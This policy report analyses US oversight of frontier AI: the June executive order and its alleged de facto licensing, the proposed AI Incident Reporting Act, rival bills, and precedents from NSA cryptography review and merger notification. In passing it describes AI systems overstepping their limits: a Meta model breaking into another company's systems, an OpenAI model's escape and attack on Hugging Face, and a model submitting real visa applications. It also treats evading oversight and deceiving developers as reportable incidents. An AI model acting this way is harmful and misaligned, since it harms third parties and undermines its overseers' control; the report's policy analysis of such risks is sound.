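Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission to release a model, and the authority can punish it for releasing one without permission. Critics say the United States now has such a system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay the Foundation for American Innovation published on 26 June, argued that the order claimed to create a voluntary testing programme but had created involuntary preapproval. It cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other lab, and that OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary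 only in name. Conner wrote both that article and the October one, so the two should not count as separate opinions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing".

Transformer objected more to this form of licensing than to licensing itself. It called the June decision arbitrary because it came after release, followed no formal test and used export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for. The government's quarrel with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or were punishing a company they disliked.

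The White House overstates the order's effect when it replies that the order forbids licensing. The clause says that "nothing in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, which means only that officials cannot use the order to create one. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place, and Commerce relied on one of them on 12 June. For the same reason, the Center for American Progress goes too far when it calls the letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. The letter and the order are legally compatible, which is one reason the clause protects companies so little.

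According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president could not create a licensing system without a statute, and courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. This is a good reason to doubt that formal licensing could last, but it applies less well to an informal request that a company accepts, because nobody then has a reason to sue. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models lasted 19 and 13 days, and a lawsuit might not have produced a ruling in that time.

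Supporters of the order also point to benefits unrelated to approving releases. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published the June essay, says the order fills gaps in cyber defence. For example, the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. This addresses the worry Vance raised in April about small towns, and it requires some contact between the government and the labs. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order laid sound foundations but should have made participation compulsory.

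On the public evidence, the United States does not have a licensing system, but in June and July it had something close to one for two companies. No lab is publicly known to have refused a request and released its model anyway, so it is unclear whether the administration would have allowed that. Refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, which knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

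The suspicion of licensing is likely to affect what labs tell officials. Anthropic gave the government weeks to test Fable and lost the model three days after launch. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and had to delay its general release. A lab deciding how fully to describe a frightening test result could reasonably conclude that candour could put its release at risk. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the scheme may also face more probing questions about their training data and their own safety tests. Outsiders would not see what a lab had left out of a briefing, but there is little sign so far that labs have stopped briefing officials. They accepted the August framework, and OpenAI later put its Astra model through a voluntary review.

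Some critics want officials to have more formal power. Anthropic, in its statement protesting the June letter, said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major bills would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026. A statute could separate the duty to tell officials from the power to stop a release, and require officials to publish their reasons for using that power.

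### Smaller and open-weight developers

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, and reportedly does not restrict them after release. Developers of these models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a month's delay, which should help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some developers told Nolan that customers might now prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and others did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. There is no evidence yet that customers have switched.

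Many smaller companies with closed models will probably fall outside the framework because their systems are not advanced enough. They have a stronger complaint about secrecy, because a company that was not at the August meeting cannot tell when its next model would qualify. The large companies know the rules, have met the officials who apply them, and can influence who the trusted partners are. Publishing the definitions would remove much of this advantage with little harm to security.

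The exclusion of open models is odd on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The weeks before release are therefore the only time officials could warn people about an open model before anyone misuses it. The usual answer is that the most capable open models are Chinese and their developers would not join an American scheme. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes a similar point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), calling the framework "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Although this is a good reason not to expect notice from Chinese developers, it doesn't justify refusing notice from an American developer who offers it.

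Early access to closed models still helps governments defend against open ones. Stamos and Clark predicted in April that the best open models would match a closed model's hacking ability six months to a year later. If they are right, officials who test a closed model see roughly what criminals will be able to download, and they have those months to prepare, as long as the lag does not shrink.

### Can officials use what they see?

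CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May is about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. This is only a rough guide, because the total includes some tests of models that were already public, and an evaluation may be anything from a quick check to weeks of work. No staff numbers are available for comparison. The GPT-5.6 review shows that the office can test a major model within a couple of weeks, with the developer's experts nearby. Regulators in other industries also question a company's engineers, but an office that depends on those engineers to interpret results will find it hard to disagree with them.

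The order provides no new money for testing and relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmarks. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse meant to coordinate patches. The order expands a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, but recruiting people and clearing them for classified work takes time. Dean Ball's impression was that most of the people building the system lacked much background in AI, and nothing in the public record contradicts this.

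Existing expertise is spread across several agencies. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the order puts Treasury in charge while the offices with most of the government's cyber knowledge are only consulted. That is true of the clearinghouse, but for testing models, the order gives the NSA and CISA equal responsibility with Treasury and lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify. The NSA probably has the most skilled hackers in the government. Its deputy director confirmed in August that it was taking a key role in the programme but did not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta reported.

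Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that defining a covered frontier model is the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Because hacking scores depend on the test conditions, the NSA has to set both those conditions and the threshold score, and revise them as models improve. If the threshold is too low, every new model will qualify and testers will have no time to look closely at any of them, but if it is too high, the first model with a dangerous new ability may not be covered.

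Testers also have to keep a model contained. In its July tests, UK AISI gave the models internet access and turned off important safety filters. This is a reasonable way to measure what models can do, but it also allowed them to contact real people. The institute is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured an evaluation. American officials who receive models with reduced safeguards face the same danger, and an understaffed review team is more likely to make this kind of mistake.

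Outsiders have few ways to judge how well the early-access framework is working. Administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reports, scientists cannot point out badly designed tests, and Congress cannot easily tell whether CAISI needs more testers.

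## The AI Incident Reporting Act: reporting a capability within seven days

The June executive order lets labs decide whether to show officials their models, but the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful models to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous incidents within seven days. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives the same month. It also covers certain abilities that have not yet caused any incident. For example, if a lab found that its unannounced model could break into power stations, it would have to report this even if the model had never attacked one. The bill comes closer than any other federal proposal of 2026 to a general duty to report capability milestones.

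### Abilities that count as incidents

Moran's list of "reportable activity" begins with incidents in the ordinary sense, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or a thief stealing its weights. A near miss also counts if serious harm was likely and only luck, or someone outside the company, prevented it. The Secretary could add categories by regulation. Three clauses cover what a model can do.

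| Ability | What the lab has found | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The model could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | The scale, speed or sophistication could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
| Weapons | The model could materially help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | It helps people who would otherwise lack the ability, and the risks are as serious as for hacking |
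| AI research | The model has shown that it can materially speed up or automate AI development | It did so "when unprompted", and the lab knows or reasonably believes that the implications could be serious |

The duty to report covers hacking and weapons abilities even if nobody has misused the model and the lab does not plan to release it. The wording is slightly awkward, because the seven days start when the lab learns that reportable activity "has occurred", and an ability is not something that occurs. A court would probably still reject the argument that an unused ability never triggers the duty, because that reading would leave the hacking and weapons clauses with almost no effect.

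Moran's bill goes much further than state law. The attack on Hugging Face in July fell below California's threshold for a report, but OpenAI would very probably have had to report it under the bill, which covers a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system even if nobody is hurt. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to produce an escape. If earlier tests had shown that the models were this good at hacking, OpenAI would have had to report that ability before the attack.

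The bill covers unusual accidents less well. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. It does not seem to have broken into anything or hidden from anyone, so a lab could reasonably conclude that no clause in Moran's list applied. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer does not mention any similar demand to report capabilities.

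### One lab, three discoveries

Suppose the bill is law and its regulations clearly cover a model that a lab has not yet announced. On 1 March, testers find that the model can break into realistic copies of power companies' networks. On 10 March, a trial shows that it gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon. On 20 March, an engineer who had asked it to tidy up some code discovers that it has also invented and tested a much better training method. The lab plans to announce the model on 17 May. It sends each report on the last permitted day, and Commerce takes the full 30 days to tell Congress.

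| Discovery | Commerce learns | Congress learns | Warning before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 1 March | 8 March | 7 April | 70 days for Commerce, 40 for Congress |
| Weapons, 10 March | 17 March | 16 April | 61 and 31 days |
| AI research, 20 March | 27 March | 26 April | 51 and 21 days |

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, officials wait at most seven days after the discovery, whatever the time of year. In a similar example, they would have waited either 36 or 127 days under the quarterly rule proposed in 2024.

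Commerce would have only 48 hours to inform Congress if a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and it would have to make labs report such risks faster. A model that only the lab's own staff can use probably poses no such risk unless it has escaped or been stolen. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, the 48-hour notice would cover evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously. The bill's text does not single out that ability, so Congress might well hear about the third discovery only after 30 days.

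The 30-day notice also has a drafting problem. It applies to reports submitted "under paragraph (2)", which in that subsection means the supplemental reports that labs send as they learn more. Read literally, the clause would let Commerce keep an ordinary first report from Congress until the lab sent a supplement. Moran probably meant the list of reportable activity, which is paragraph (2) of the previous subsection. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

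The case of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what the bill might have changed. Officials had at least nine days' warning before the announcement, and Congress may have had none. Under the bill, if Anthropic already had good reason to believe on 24 February that the model was dangerously good at hacking, its report would have been due on 3 March, 35 days before the announcement. Congressional leaders would have heard by 2 April, five days before the announcement. If the company reached that belief only on 15 March, the report would have been due on 22 March, and Congress might have heard after the public did.

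### Ten legislators and a limited set of uses

Commerce would inform ten people in Congress:

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate
- the chairs of the House committees on science, energy and commerce, and intelligence
- the chairs of the Senate committees on commerce, energy and intelligence

The bill requires Commerce to tell ten members of Congress about each report, but not to give them the report itself. Committee chairs come from the majority party in each chamber, so if one party controls both chambers, only two of the ten will belong to the other party. Adding the senior minority member of each committee would make the notice properly bipartisan with almost no loss of secrecy.

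The public would not see the reports, which are exempt from federal and state open-records laws. Commerce could pass them to other federal agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, but the bill does not mention state governments or foreign testers such as UK AISI. It does not require anyone to warn the companies whose systems a model could attack, although agencies could use the information to do so.

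Officials could not use a report as evidence against the lab in court, and no government could use the information in it to "regulate" the lab or take enforcement action against it. These limits are meant to encourage candour, but they have a large exception, which lets agencies use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could almost certainly use the hacking report in the example to help power companies find their weak points. It is less clear whether Commerce could use it to justify another letter like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Such a letter would restrict the lab, but its stated purpose would be to prevent a risk.

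As written, the exception seems to override the restrictions, because nothing in them may limit that kind of use. Officials would still need another law that let them issue the order, and Moran has also proposed one. His bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, a lab would have to assume that reporting a dangerous ability could lead to a shutdown. This seems hard to avoid, since few people would want a law that left officials unable to act on an immediate danger they knew about.

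Commerce could demand records, compel testimony and investigate whether a company had complied. The penalty would be up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offence. If the lab in the example reported its hacking discovery only on the day of the announcement, it would be 70 days late and could owe as much as $140 million. The Secretary would have to consider good faith and other mitigating factors, so the fine could be much smaller. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

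### Can a secret model be a covered one?

The duty applies only to a "covered model", defined as one that the Secretary has designated, so it cannot cover a model that officials have never heard of.

Officials probably would not have to name a model for the Act to cover it. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks. A regulation could designate every model above a certain threshold, including models officials don't know about. Designating models one at a time would require a new regulation for each, and a lab could release several before officials finished. A lab's lawyers might still argue that an unannounced model is not covered until Commerce lists it, so the bill would be safer with a sentence ruling this out. Designating only the company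 would not be enough, because the duty to report concerns activity related to a covered model.

The threshold matters just as much. The bill directs the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model is capable of the reportable activity. If that were the only test, a lab would have to find out whether its model was dangerous before it knew whether the law applied. The words "or other" allow a simpler design. The law would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a dangerous ability in a covered model would trigger a report. To catch small but dangerous models, the regulations could also cover any model that the developer knew had one of the listed abilities.

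### When a lab "knows, or reasonably believes"

The seven days would begin when a lab believed, on reasonable grounds, that its model could help with serious attacks, even if it did not yet have proof. For the imaginary model in the opening section, a few surprising scores in week 9 might lead to a report in week 10, ten weeks before the announcement. If the lab could instead wait for its confirmed result in week 15, the report would come in week 16.

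Several parts of the bill favour the earlier date. The hacking and weapons clauses cover what a model "could" do. The Secretary must design the rules so that labs can report before they have all the facts, and labs can correct their reports later. But an early snapshot that solves a few exercises may still be far from able to threaten critical infrastructure, depending largely on whether the exercises resemble real attacks.

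The bill does not specify whose belief within a company starts the seven days. A tester might be convinced on Monday, the head of security on Thursday and the chief executive a month later. If only the chief executive's belief counts, a lab could delay the deadline by keeping its leaders uninformed. If any tester's belief counts, the company might miss a deadline it did not know about. A regulation could reasonably start the seven days when the result reaches whoever runs dangerous-capability testing, and require companies to pass such results to that person promptly.

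Each report must give the date or approximate period of discovery. Because Commerce could also inspect test records, a company that said it had learned of a capability in April would have to explain a high score from February. This would discourage labs from confirming results slowly, but only if someone at Commerce had the time and skill to read the records.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

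The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a frontier developer's plan for federal law, notes that it is hard to define which incidents are "critical" enough to report. Defining which abilities to report is harder, because there is no stolen file or injured person to point to. The hacking clause leaves labs to decide what counts as "materially" helping an attack and when the resulting risk would be "serious".

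Setting the standard too low or too high would cause the same problems as it would for the NSA's threshold under the June order. A low standard would be especially bad here because the bill does not require a capability to be new. Every leading model since Mythos may meet the hacking definition, so a lab might have to report each covered model, and perhaps each important snapshot, for hacking capabilities that officials already knew its predecessor had.

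The bill directs the Secretary to minimise ambiguity and duplication as far as practicable, so the Secretary could write a sensible rule. For example, after a lab's first report on hacking, the rule could require another only when a model clearly did better or needed much less human help. The lab would also have to report the first time any of its models showed a different dangerous ability. Unlike the NSA's threshold, this rule would be in public regulations, so outsiders could at least criticise it.

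### The word "unprompted"

The AI research clause is narrower than the other two, mainly because a covered model must have shown the ability "when unprompted". Language models act on some instruction, even if it is only a standing order to keep working, so a strict reading would make the clause almost useless.

On a looser reading, the clause applies when nobody asked the model to do AI research. That would cover the discovery on 20 March, when the engineer had asked only for tidier code. But it would exclude a lab that told a thousand copies of its model to design the next model and found that they could. Labs are much more likely to discover this ability by deliberately trying it than by accident, so the clause would miss most discoveries.

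"Unprompted" might also mean that the model works without detailed human guidance after the first request. Moran's press release supports this reading, because it describes evidence that a model can "autonomously" accelerate the development of more powerful systems. This is the most sensible of the three readings, but a press release cannot change a statute's wording. Replacing "when unprompted" with "with little human guidance" would fix the problem. If the wording stays the same, the Secretary could probably fix the problem by using the power to add new categories, though a future Secretary might not want to.

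Moran had some reason to limit the clause, because ordinary coding assistants already speed up AI development and officials would learn nothing new from reports on all of them. The requirement that the implications could be serious already deals with part of this problem. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes another approach, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. The sponsors were responding to a July statement, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, on developing the tools to pace automated AI development. Regular measurement suits this ability to develop later models better than a single report, because the ability is likely to grow gradually, with no obvious date to report.

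### A reason not to test

Like most of the reporting schemes proposed since 2023, the bill does not require labs to test their models, so a company that never ran a biology trial would probably have nothing to report and owe no penalty. If the bill also covered what a company should have known, companies would have less reason to avoid finding out what their models can do.

The strength of this incentive would depend on the capability. Labs will keep measuring hacking ability whatever the law requires, because customers pay for models that find software flaws. They will also learn how well their models do AI research from their own engineers, who use the models every day. Biological weapons are the main worry, because trials of whether a model can help make them are slow and expensive, a frightening result attracts no customers, and employees who write software are unlikely to discover the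 capability by chance.

Labs have other reasons to test, including their own safety policies and California's law. Moran's limits on how governments may use reports would also make a bad result somewhat less damaging to a lab. These help, but a lab that wanted to know less could still run easier tests or stop at the first reassuring score.

The bill would work better alongside a duty to look for dangerous abilities. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) nearly included one. It would require large developers to explain publicly how they assess whether each model has an ability that could cause a catastrophe, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own framework. A lab could not then easily skip biology tests and say it had found nothing.

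### What the other proposals would require

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would not count a capability as an incident. Its "critical safety incidents" are unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model dangerously deceiving its developer outside a test designed to cause deception. A test showing that an obedient model could shut down a power grid fits none of these categories. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four require no harm and that companies would have 72 hours to report.

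Officials might still learn of some capabilities through a separate duty. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also lists a requirement that large developers report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. But in the July text, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A company that spent billions and sold nothing, as Safe Superintelligence might, would not be subject to the duties that apply only to large developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these provisions may have changed.

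Two proposals from early December rely more on testing before a model is used than on fast reporting. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The evaluators could find a dangerous ability themselves, even in a model the company never meant to sell. The draft would also require incident reports, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not define an incident. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials might therefore learn of an ability only when the company wanted to release the model, and perhaps not at all if it never did.

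Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators, rather than labs, report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A capability could be reportable if it created such a risk, but an evaluator might reasonably decide that a model kept inside a lab did not create one. An outside evaluator has less reason than the lab to stay quiet, though the lab could be paying the evaluator. OpenAI's proposal to strengthen California's law, described earlier, would apparently not make a capability reportable on its own.

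| Proposal | Trigger | Is an ability alone enough? | Timing | Recipient | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | An incident, near miss or listed ability | Yes for hacking and weapons, sometimes for AI research | Within seven days | Commerce, which informs Congress | Respond to risks, but not regulate the lab |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | One of four kinds of incident | No, though large developers also report catastrophic risks | Within 72 hours for incidents | A new Commerce office | Oversee developers and their auditors |
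| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal or external use, or an incident | Evaluators could find it without a report | Before use; deadline for incidents unclear | Government evaluators in the lab | Test the model, block it |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Apparently not | Before release | Independent evaluators and a Commerce regulator | Approve or refuse release |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator finds an imminent risk | Only if it creates such a risk | Within 72 hours of the assessment | Commerce | Seek to block the model |

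None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House referred Moran's bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and the committee does not appear to have acted on it since. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in the same committee. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, though the two are still talking. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December but have not introduced it as a bill. Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December. Anthropic's draft has no known sponsor.

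The bill has little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January. Moran, who introduced his bill without a co-sponsor, would then need Democratic help to revive it.

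### Arguments for and against the bill

Moran calls the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to a Reuters story that PYMNTS summarised. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said the government needs "a reliable window" into models with dangerous abilities, and that the bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that it would let leaders respond before incidents became bigger threats. The Mythos dates suggest that the bill could indeed give the government more time. A statute would also avoid the main legal objection to President Biden's reporting requirement.

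GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* gives another reason for a federal reporting duty. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, or voluntary disclosures by AI companies and their victims. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents. Moran's bill would let Commerce investigate whether a lab had reported on time, but it would not require anyone to investigate what caused the incident.

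Companies could fairly object to the vague wording, especially with daily penalties. A small developer might struggle to judge when a chemistry result becomes a national security risk, and a large one might send dozens of reports just to be safe. Clear regulations would resolve most of these problems. The bill also requires Commerce to protect the reports but provides no money for this.

People who want binding safety standards object that a lab could report a dangerous capability on time, keep using the model and still comply with Moran's bill. A reporting law leaves most safety decisions to the company, and Jacobs, arguing for the SAFE AI Act, said that "no industry gets to police itself". But her bill's main measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues, while Commerce would have six months to write Moran's regulations. Moran seems to accept that reporting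 is not enough, since he introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu a month later.

His reporting bill also does not specify who at Commerce would read the reports. It names neither CAISI, which has the testers, nor BIS, which has experience with compulsory surveys. If the Secretary had not chosen and staffed an office before the first report arrived, the report could go unread even if the lab met its seven-day deadline.

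## Advance notice in cryptography, mergers and software security

Most AI notice schemes are new or have not been put into practice, but governments have received early notice in other fields for decades. American cryptographers began voluntarily showing their papers to the NSA in the early 1980s. Companies planning large mergers have had to notify US officials since 1978. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours.

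| System | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of cryptography papers | An author submits a paper to a journal | At the same time | The NSA | Suggest changes, cuts or a delay, which the author may refuse |
| US merger notification | A planned deal above a set value | Usually 30 days before the deal closes | Two antitrust agencies | Demand more information, challenge the deal |
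| China's flaw-reporting rule | A company discovers a flaw | Within 48 hours | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Share it with the police ministry and a national response centre, which passes it on |

### Cryptography papers and the NSA

In the 1970s university researchers began inventing powerful ways to encrypt messages. Until then the NSA, which reads foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, had the subject almost to itself. It regarded one of the new methods as classified, although it accepted that the inventors had seen no secret material.

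The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that some American encoding machines also dated from soon after the Second World War, and that new ideas could make them obsolete sooner. But businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud, so too much secrecy could also make the country less safe.

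The dispute became public in 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a society of engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at its coming symposium might break arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The society went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

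When George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, sought a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After widely reported protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

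Two years later Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He warned that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the NSA might fund the work instead. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the story reached the front page of the New York Times. The NSF funded both researchers. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need classifying, and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography research to the NSA at the same time as to other experts for comment.

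In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a trial of voluntary review instead.

Under the trial, an author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

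By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but he doesn't describe the changes it wanted. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of authors seem to have taken part.

Davida, a member of the group, was the only one to vote against the plan. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because a journal was already considering each paper while the agency read it.

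The practice later faded, probably for reasons already visible in 1982. Voluntary review suited a field of a few dozen people who mostly worked with one another. As companies took up cryptography, the NSA had to persuade a growing number of people it didn't know to submit papers, with little to offer them in return. Relations with academics also remained poor. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in research grants and NSA review of conference papers among the practices that had provoked conflict.

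### What the cryptography review suggests for AI

There are even fewer leading AI labs now than there were cryptographers in 1982, and the NSA again has the expertise to judge at least their models' hacking abilities. The agency objected to only about 4% of the papers it saw, so expert reviewers without legal power do not necessarily object to everything. But 46 papers are a small sample, and apparently none was the blockbuster the NSA feared. Nobody knows whether an author would have held back a career-making paper because the agency asked. Similarly, a lab's cooperation over ordinary models is weak evidence that it would cooperate over one that could put it far ahead of its rivals.

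The appeal committee is worth copying. In June 2026 Anthropic thought officials had exaggerated a minor jailbreak, but it had no independent panel to appeal to. A modern committee would need different members, because letting the president's science adviser choose the majority would no longer make it independent. The White House science office was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

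A cryptography paper was also much easier to review than an AI model is. It was finished when it arrived, and a mathematician who read it carefully would know nearly everything that mattered about the discovery. An AI lab may not understand a surprising test score until weeks after reporting it, and by then the model may have changed.

The NSA's review of a paper before publication also came early enough to prevent most of the harm, because the danger depended on who might read it. An AI model can escape, or a thief can copy it, while only the lab knows about it, so a review shortly before release could come too late to prevent the harm.

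### Merger notification

Before 1976 American companies could merge first and let officials object later. Courts were reluctant to break up a combined company, even when the merger had been illegal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of that year made companies give notice before large deals, according to the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both receive the notices.

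Whether a deal must be reported depends mainly on its value and, for some deals, on the size of the companies. The value threshold rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million in February 2025. Buyer and seller normally both file, and they must then wait 30 days before closing, or 15 days for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale.

If one of the agencies needs more information, it sends a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then substantially comply and usually wait another 30 days. If two companies file on 1 March, receive a second request on 30 March and finish answering it on 30 June, officials have until 30 July to decide whether to challenge the deal. The companies may merge if officials do nothing by then.

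This system lets officials look briefly at many deals and closely at a few. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025. Officials could have sent second requests for 1,944 of these, but they opened initial investigations into only 189 and sent second requests for 41, or about 2%. An AI office could similarly receive a short notice for every new model and ask detailed questions about the few that looked worrying. The quarterly rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 also had two steps, but it set no deadline for officials to send their questions.

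For most mergers, 30 days is the minimum wait unless officials agree to shorten it, whereas the 30 days in the June executive order on AI is a maximum. Officials agreed to 265 of 911 requests to shorten the merger wait in fiscal 2025, but to only three of 858 the year before.

### Enforcing a duty to notify

A company that breaks the merger rules could owe up to $53,088 a day in 2025. The largest penalty for failing to file, according to the FTC, is the combined $12 million that Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay over Edwards' purchase of the device maker JC Medical. Edwards completed that purchase 24 hours before it signed a deal to buy JenaValve, which was developing a similar heart valve. A court later blocked the JenaValve deal, but Edwards already owned JC Medical.

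Some companies file but hide information. The Justice Department has accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings, and sometimes of not filing at all. The department puts the maximum penalty at more than $650 million, and the case is pending.

Officials find unreported mergers by reading the news and listening to competitors, customers and suppliers. This works because a change of owner is hard to hide from the people who do business with a company. A new AI model that a company uses only internally leaves far fewer traces, so an AI office would have to rely more on inspections and on employees willing to report their employer.

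The merger rules also forbid companies to start operating as one during the waiting period. EP Energy let its buyers take over significant parts of its daily operations before their deal closed, and the three companies involved agreed to pay $5.6 million. An AI lab can similarly use a new model in its own research while officials are still testing it. The August framework reportedly limits such use, but the June order does not.

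A merger is a defined event, with named parties, a price and a closing date, yet companies still go to court over what they must report about it. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down a more detailed notification form that had been in use for a year. The FTC has appealed and meanwhile accepts the older form, which it considers insufficient for modern mergers.

Labs discover capabilities gradually, so a lab and a regulator could disagree about when the duty to report began. One solution is to tie reports to events with clear dates, such as the start of a large training run, the first use by staff and the first access by outsiders. Each report would cover every important capability found so far. The lab would also have to send updates, because it might discover something alarming the day after filing.

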